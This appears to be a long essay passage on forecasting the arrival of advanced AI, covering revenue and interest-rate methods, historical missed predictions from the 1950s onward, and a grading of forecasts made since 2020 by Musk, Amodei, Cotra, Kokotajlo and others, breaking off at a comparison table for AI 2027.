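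The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one way to date the Automated Coder. It fits an exponential curve to the leading company's revenue and its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points the index has risen, and in August the index was gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 suggested using the combined income of all software engineers as a yardstick.

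The revenue guess matters less than one might expect. The table shows how long Anthropic's revenue would take to grow from $47 billion in May 2026 to various levels. The two middle thresholds are illustrative, and the last column is based on world output of about $117 trillion a year.

| Growth per year | $500 billion | $1 trillion | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 18 months | 23 months | 4.9 years |
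| 7 times | 15 months | 19 months | 4.0 years |
| 10 times | 12 months | 16 months | 3.4 years |
| 85 times | 6 months | 8 months | 1.8 years |

Doubling the threshold delays the date by no more than about five months. The growth rate matters more, and the AI Futures Project expects it to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Its method leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and the share of a company's chips that serve customers.

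In August the group combined this method with two others, time horizons and coding uplift, and gave coding uplift the most weight. Lifland and colleagues reported the resulting median dates for an Automated Coder as November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that the three methods gave him nearly the same answer. But he guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its views.

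The last row of the table is Anthropic's actual growth rate over the five and a half months to May. If that rate continued, the company's revenue would equal today's world output in early 2028. At the same rate, revenue would reach roughly $500 billion by late November 2026, more than twice the combined total Wiblin thought Anthropic and OpenAI were on track for by the end of the year.

Some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, and that part can't be repeated. The supply of chips also limits growth. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by about half between December 2025 and July 2026, although the price of computing power usually falls by around 30% a year. Todd would expect such a rise if AI were becoming nearly as valuable as human workers, because the price of running an AI worker should then move toward a white-collar wage, about $50 an hour in the United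 States. In the spring an H100 cost about $2 an hour, and he estimates that it could run ten workers at GPT-5's level, which is about 20 cents an hour for each. So far the rise in rents looks like the result of a chip shortage, not of AI replacing office staff.

At $47 billion, Anthropic's revenue was about 0.04% of world output. Even if it grew only fivefold a year, it would pass today's world output in about five years. Before then, either its growth will slow sharply or the world economy will start to grow at an unprecedented rate. Revenue would look the same in both cases for the first few years, so we can't use it to tell which will happen.

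### From test scores to economic effects

AI outperforms people on more and more benchmarks, but its economic impact seems to be growing more slowly. Hong and colleagues attribute this "productivity paradox" to the benchmarks. Many compare new models with older ones rather than with people, many cover only work that is easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models to score well on them.

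If they are right, the delay comes partly from slow adoption and partly from AI being able to do less of the work than its scores suggest. Both could help explain why the software teams Narayanan described release features only moderately faster even though AI writes nearly all their code. A near-term forecaster can accept this and still expect a sudden change once AI handles the whole process.

Hong and colleagues explain why the change might be abrupt. When AI's work meets 65% of an employer's standards, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, so the employer saves little. When AI reaches the full standard, the employer can hand the task over entirely. Test scores could therefore rise for years with little economic effect, followed by a large effect over the last few points. But tasks would reach the full standard at different times, which would spread the effect out.

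Cost and the content of jobs should spread the change out further. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, point out that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, for which a cheaper model would matter more than a smarter one. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, but by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs.

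### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a different kind of forecast, because investors lose money if they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if people expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term interest rates would be high. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to offer more. The usual formula is:

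real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

"Real" means after inflation, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The risk of extinction counts as extra impatience. With an impatience of 1% and a θ of 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% would give 31%.

A forecaster who is unsure expects a much smaller effect, because a bond is still worth having if the transformation doesn't come. Say there is a probability p that, by the time a bond pays out after T years, money has become almost worthless to its owner, through either wealth or death. The real rate then rises by −ln(1 − p) / T:

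| Chance of transformation | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 35% | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

In 2025 the US government could borrow for ten years at a real rate of about 2%. Investors as a group evidently did not see a 35% chance of a transformation within the decade, or the rate would have been much higher. A 5 or 10% chance would be hard to detect, since government deficits and central banks also move rates by a point or so. The 2025 rate also predates the evidence that changed many forecasts in November 2026.

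Interest rates are also an imperfect guide to what investors believe about AI. A trader who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays only if other investors come to agree while money is still worth having. Mispricing could therefore last longer than in an ordinary market. The formula also uses overall consumption growth, while the gains from AI might go mostly to the owners of chips and AI companies. Workers who expected to lose their wages would save more, which would push rates down.

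A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous. Wiblin estimates that the technology industry is investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026, and borrowing on that scale can raise rates whatever lenders believe about superintelligence.

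## Missed predictions from the 1950s to the 2010s

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of the dates they gave have passed. Critics of the 2027 forecasts often bring this up. But some of the famous quotations seem more reasonable in context, and one may have been invented. People who doubted AI have also been badly wrong.

### Simon's ten years

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had machines that think, learn and create. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that computers would do four things within ten years.

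| Prediction for 1967 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | Up to 59 years late: the results of 2026 clearly qualify, and people can argue about earlier ones |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to score, because Simon named no critics and set no standard |
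| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Has not happened |

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length. Simon and Newell divided problems into well-structured ones, which a known method can solve, and ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. This is close to today's distinction between well-specified and messy tasks. They admitted that most of an executive's decisions were ill-structured and that computers had made little progress with them. But they thought heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding a solution, had brought such problems within reach. Simon warned that examples of successful programs were "still very few".

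The best of those examples was their own Logic Theorist. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that it had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Their chess program did much worse. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old who had just learned the game.

Shorter-term forecasts from the same years failed too. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did. In 1957 another researcher promised that within two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimate was that a reliable print reader was five years away. By 1963 a specialist expected such machines to handle only very uniform text, such as typewritten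 pages, for the foreseeable future.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was 1980, or 1985 at the latest, and the forecast still hasn't come true. The best AI agents complete about a sixth of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the AI managers of the shop and the café have to hire people for the physical work.

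Muehlhauser thinks Simon's line sounds more extreme than it was, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including some manual work and face-to-face services. This is only a partial defense, because a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job and still be worse at it than a machine. If a machine is ten times as good as a person at bookkeeping and twice as good at carpentry, the person has a comparative advantage in carpentry. Simon's later remark was about which jobs people would do, so it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

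### The quotation Minsky denied

In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years". It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Other researchers supposedly thought this a bit hopeful and estimated fifteen years. Minsky's forecast thus meant 1973 to 1978 and his colleagues' meant 1985, but no such machine existed by 1985.

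Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. He later called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. He also complained that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, though nobody had demonstrated the robot to him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

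Minsky said that in those days he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought building an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

Minsky's own writings contain a milder error. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is about 25 or 30 years, so the deadline passed in the 1990s with the problem still unsolved. In 1961, aged 33, he had written that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but the forecast is harder to fault because he wrote "may".

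### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good is famous for the intelligence explosion, but he also gave dates for it, and changed them several times.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, which could then design better ones | 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that people could educate and ask to design its successor | 1978 |
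| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these dates have passed. AI in 2026 beats the best mathematicians at some famous problems, but it doesn't meet Good's definition, which requires surpassing people at every intellectual activity. His central date for such a machine had also moved further away, from 20 years ahead in 1959 to 24 years ahead in 1970.

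He openly acknowledged how little evidence he had. In 1962 he reasoned that the hard part was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only slightly more. He offered 1978 "for what it is worth". The failure of his 1965 forecast is weak evidence against him, since he claimed only better-than-even odds. His last forecast, a range ending in 2004, failed more clearly.

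Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He repeated those dates and stood by them in notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). He was right that such intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and the period he gave has four years left. But his plainer forecast of 1993 allowed thirty years, which ended in 2023.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing had expected machines to fool judges about 30% of the time by 2000. Kurzweil's prediction, as worded, doesn't specify how long the conversation should last. Language models have already passed five-minute versions of the test, so he will probably be able to claim success under easy rules,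 but that wouldn't show that a machine can fool an expert judge for hours.

### Dreyfus and chess

Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, noticed that AI projects kept succeeding early with the easy part of a problem and then getting stuck on the rest. Machine translation was his best example. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries, but government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations.

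Dreyfus thought the difficulty was one of principle. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 7 in checkers. Looking ahead three moves by each player gives some 729 million possible sequences in chess and fewer than 120,000 in checkers. People seem to consider fewer than a hundred positions before they move. Dreyfus argued that they first sense which part of the board matters, from clues at the fringes of their attention, and only then calculate. He believed digital computers couldn't do this, so they would make little progress in chess or Go and none in natural language. He wrote that they were near their limit and that significant advances would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

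In 1967 the computer scientist Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". According to Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he protested that this had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. He had a point about that sentence, but his claim that the boundary was near is harder to defend.

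The game proves little, since Dreyfus was a poor player. He called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as a beginner. The program's other results are better evidence. The Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) describes it as the first computer to play a person in a chess tournament, where it earned a rating of 1400, the level of a good high-school player. Thirty years later a digital computer beat the world champion. Digital computers have since mastered Go and now write fluent prose in many languages.

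Papert identified the weakness in Dreyfus's argument in 1968. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the tiny machines of his day, and never asked whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. By 2015 an ordinary smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran some of the early chess programs.

Muehlhauser is much kinder to Dreyfus. He expected to find the 1965 paper unconvincing, but after reading it he decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks that when Dreyfus calls something impossible for a digital computer, Dreyfus means a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Neural networks support this reading to some extent, because they learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, which is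 closer to what Dreyfus thought intelligence required. But they run on digital computers, and Dreyfus had said explicitly that a different kind of machine would be necessary, which was wrong.

Dreyfus also declared victory too soon. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." Within ten years, neural networks had transformed the field.

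### Ninety-five dates

Famous quotations are a poor sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to be more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

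Stuart Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median. He did not adjust the dates of forecasts for AI slightly below or above human level.

The predicted dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common between experts, but they also clustered somewhat. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these too looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing of value, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

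They had expected this, because studies of expertise find that people become good at judgments they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on, and nobody gets feedback on the date of human-level AI. They also thought that people are much better at predicting how long hard work will take than at predicting when someone will have an insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who later led the large survey of AI researchers, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had reached their prediction. One of its categories, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. Good and Kurzweil, among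 others, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by what people worked on.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though each is small. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or whose dates are more accurate. Sotala (2016) accepted Grace's correction but argued that the wider conclusion holds, since experts still contradict each other, many past predictions have failed, and forecasters get no feedback. That seems right. The evidence is a reason to distrust any single expert's date,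 but it doesn't show that experts know no more than anyone else.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so short-range predictions fail first. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predict AI in ten years, ten in twenty and ten in thirty. By 2012, sixty of these ninety predictions have failed. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although ten-year predictions make up only a third of the total. If failed predictions look like the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then the older predictions must have differed from the newer ones.

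The group also found similar waiting times in forecasts from before and after 2000, using a cleaned-up dataset of 65 predictions with duplicates removed. Only the six forecasts from before 1980 stood out. All six gave waiting times below the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away can be reasonable, though they look suspicious, as if people were choosing a date near enough to be exciting and too far off to embarrass them. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, because it depends on a discovery that could come at any time, will always put the 50% point about twenty years away. They could say "twenty years" in 1980 and again in 2000 without contradicting themselves, but they couldn't claim to have learned much in between.

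### The Maes-Garreau law

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. He named this the Maes-Garreau law, after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Some of those could be coincidence, since many people of all ages predict AI in twenty years, which for a sixty-year-old is close to the end of a normal life.

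The law also implies that older people should expect AI sooner, because they have less time left. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time is −0.017, practically zero. Wishful thinking may still influence individual forecasters, but the law fails both tests as a general claim.

### How common the early optimism was

Muehlhauser examined the common claim that AI has a history of repeated hype. He found one period, from 1956 to about 1973, in which prominent researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. After that, most of them had learned to be careful.

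The second AI boom, in the 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge of one narrow job. One saved a computer manufacturer an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser knows of only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all of them extrapolations of computing power. In 1984, AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" to warn each other about inflated expectations. The disappointment that followed was about the market for expert systems, so it is very weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

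Even in the first period the optimists may not have been typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Most of them were too early, since the fifty years ended in 2022, but as a group they were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky. AI Impacts found that their median of about fifty years was later than the medians of most surveys since 2005, although the survey seems to have offered no choices between 20 and 50 years.

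Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, heard Minsky and McCarthy make their case at a 1961 panel and wasn't persuaded. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

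Most early papers on AI gave no date, and people who expect nothing dramatic have less reason to publish a forecast. Of the 65 predictions in the cleaned-up data, Muehlhauser traced 46 to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. A search that started from other social circles might have found quite different dates.

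Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have been fooled. He thinks he might well have been if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours of reading, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had come across Dreyfus. He admits that he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

Hindsight also affects which critics people go back to. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong announced a later paper that included Dreyfus as a case study, and a reader objected that Dreyfus was only there because he had been partly right. Few people reread Mortimer Taube, a librarian who argued in 1961 that a theorem in logic rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four chapters.

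## How forecasts made since 2020 have turned out

Since 2020, many forecasters have predicted what AI would do within a few months or years, often in numbers. As of early December 2026, enough of the predicted dates have passed to grade the best-known forecasts.

| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Deadline or probability | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | A year-by-year story of AI | Up to 2026 | Close on AI systems and revenue, wrong on propaganda and chip supply | Mixed |
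| Gary Marcus | March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | None | Large gains every year since | Too cautious |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI reaches Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | "Probably" by the end of 2025 | Did not happen | Too early |
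| 421 people in an online survey | Winter 2024–25 | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too cautious |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Three to six months | About half of Anthropic's merged code after seven months | Too early |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not so far | Open |
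| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Pace of progress in 2025 and 2026 | Month by month | About 65% of that pace by February 2026, 70 to 90% by August | Too early |
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | Longest time horizon at the end of 2026 | Median of 24 hours | About a working week by November | Too cautious |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | AI speeds up progress at least 1.7-fold by November | Under 4% in its most aggressive model | Happened, if METR is right | Too cautious |

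People remember famous forecasts partly because they went wrong, so the table probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is less selective. Each edition ends with about ten predictions, and its team grades them all in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But a hit rate of about half is hard to judge without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand.

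### Musk, Amodei and Anthropic

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He didn't say how to test this, but AI was not close at the end of 2025 by any ordinary meaning of the words. The best model METR had measured by then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

On August 31, 2026, Musk wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk had quietly postponed an earlier deadline by two years. Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet on each forecast, 20 months before the first deadline and 16 months before the second, and got no answer either time.

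In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that after twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. This forecast is harder to score because he did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

For the software industry as a whole, the forecast clearly failed. After six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI produced about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of code that went into production.

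Ryan Greenblatt judged the prediction more generously and considered only Anthropic's code. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written seven months after the prediction, he estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged code, and probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts are also counted. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

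Greenblatt also worked out how wrong the forecast was. If Amodei's median was four and a half months, he gave the event roughly a 65% chance of happening within six months, and so a 35% chance of not happening by then. Greenblatt thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, so he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. That is a modest difference, and Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei had not clearly admitted the error.

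By January 2026, Anthropic was saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code behind new versions of Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). By that measure, the forecast came true about four months late. Anthropic's figure for all merged code in May was "more than 80%", so that share may or may not have reached 90% by then.

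After a full year, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI probably was writing 90% of all new lines of code, but that Amodei had made the change sound too simple. People now use AI to write programs that nobody would have written before, so AI has not just taken over nine-tenths of the old work. This also limits what the forecast could show about a tipping point. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

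Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is much more ambitious. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In a fuller description, Amodei adds that these systems could work alone for weeks, run as millions of copies, and operate at 10 to 100 times human speed.

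In the fall of 2025 Greenblatt proposed a way to check this forecast. According to Redwood Research, he thought such AI should be able, almost without human help, to do AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027.

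Greenblatt also described the steps that would have to come first. By September 2026, AI would make research engineers about five times as fast and complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. It would automate research engineering fully or almost fully by December, and AI research as a whole the following February.

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's staff report larger speed-ups than Greenblatt's sketch requires, and AI now often completes very large software projects whose results are easy to check, which the sketch forecast for the fall. But METR found this fall that AI still could not do the most important parts of model training on its own. AI also does far worse at open-ended office work than at mathematics.

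Missing the December step would make the early 2027 forecast very unlikely to come true. However, Greenblatt's reasons for doubt have weakened. He extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but the best models reached that in the spring. A deliberate slowdown could also make the forecast harder to judge. Amodei has been calling for one, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

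### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters' 2.3% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people worked in teams to forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later graded the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests.

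| Test | Superforecasters' probability of what happened | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because someone who misjudges the general pace of AI will be wrong about all of them together. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. The participants also had to stop updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

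Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not clearly beat that rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy across all 38 questions, only some of which were about AI, and their beliefs about whether AI or anything else would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The institute concluded that such accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-run views are most credible.

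Some of the tournament's boldest AI forecasts are still open. Rose Hadshar, who analyzed them with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave 9%, but there were only five of them.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The record then was about five hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after the model that held the record.

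Cotra decided that the January forecast was far too cautious and, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November results put the best public models at about 40 hours, or a working week. The January median was too low, though its range nearly included the result. The revised guess looks too high by a factor of more than two, but unreleased models may do better, and the year is not quite over.

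Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, with no people needed, by the end of 2026. Other forecasters called this estimate a bit high in January, but after Opus 4.6 Cotra thought it was about right again. So far, AI has not taken over all AI research.

Cotra made ten more predictions about particular tasks, giving five of them about an 80% chance each of happening in 2026 and the other five about a 20% chance each. In August, with help from two AI models, Cotra graded them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

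| Field | 80% prediction | In August | 20% prediction | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a 4-minute film with a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
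| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text game as good as the best ones | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably met |

If Cotra's probabilities are right, AI should reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of December, four in the first group and one in the second. It had reached about four by mid-August, compared with the three expected at an even pace. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% sooner than predicted.

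Mathematics brought most of the surprise, while video and logistics progressed roughly as forecast. Cotra had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. That may be why AI's results look so much better here than in the café and the shop.

### The wall

In 2022 Marcus published an essay in *Nautilus* called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind all the leading AI models. The title was wrong, because models are still trained this way and have since improved quickly on nearly every test.

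Marcus can defend a narrower claim, that making networks bigger would not be enough. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and letting models reason before they answer. He also points out in his September essay that models still make things up. But he set no date or score that would prove him wrong, so his claim is even harder to grade than Musk's.

Williams, who leans toward the sceptics, writes that people who expect superintelligence soon seem to have predicted AI capabilities better than many of their critics. His examples are the Olympiad forecast and an essay by Kokotajlo, but Musk's forecast is a counterexample.

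### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He forecast events one year at a time, the method he and his colleagues later used for *AI 2027*.

He expected excitement about chatbots to build through 2023 and revenue to cover the cost of training. He thought models would write "notes to self" while working out an answer, which is now called chain of thought. He wrote that by 2025 it would be fashionable to run models longer and combine them in "bureaucracies", where one copy hands work to another and a third checks it. Companies now sell such systems as AI agents. He named 2026 as the year AI assistants would finally arrive.

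*Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten jokes that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda, which did not come.

Clara Collier went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) and found more mistakes. He had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse because companies built new factories more slowly than he thought they would. He had also expected companies to train AI agents on games like Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead.

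Graders disagree about Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists it among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo admits that parts of his essay were not numerical enough to score. The evaluation also found that his accuracy fell with each year, as one would expect, since each year of the story builds on the last.

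### The first eighteen months of AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave far more numbers, so its authors could grade it more strictly. The table compares some of them with reality.

| Measure | In the scenario or its model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
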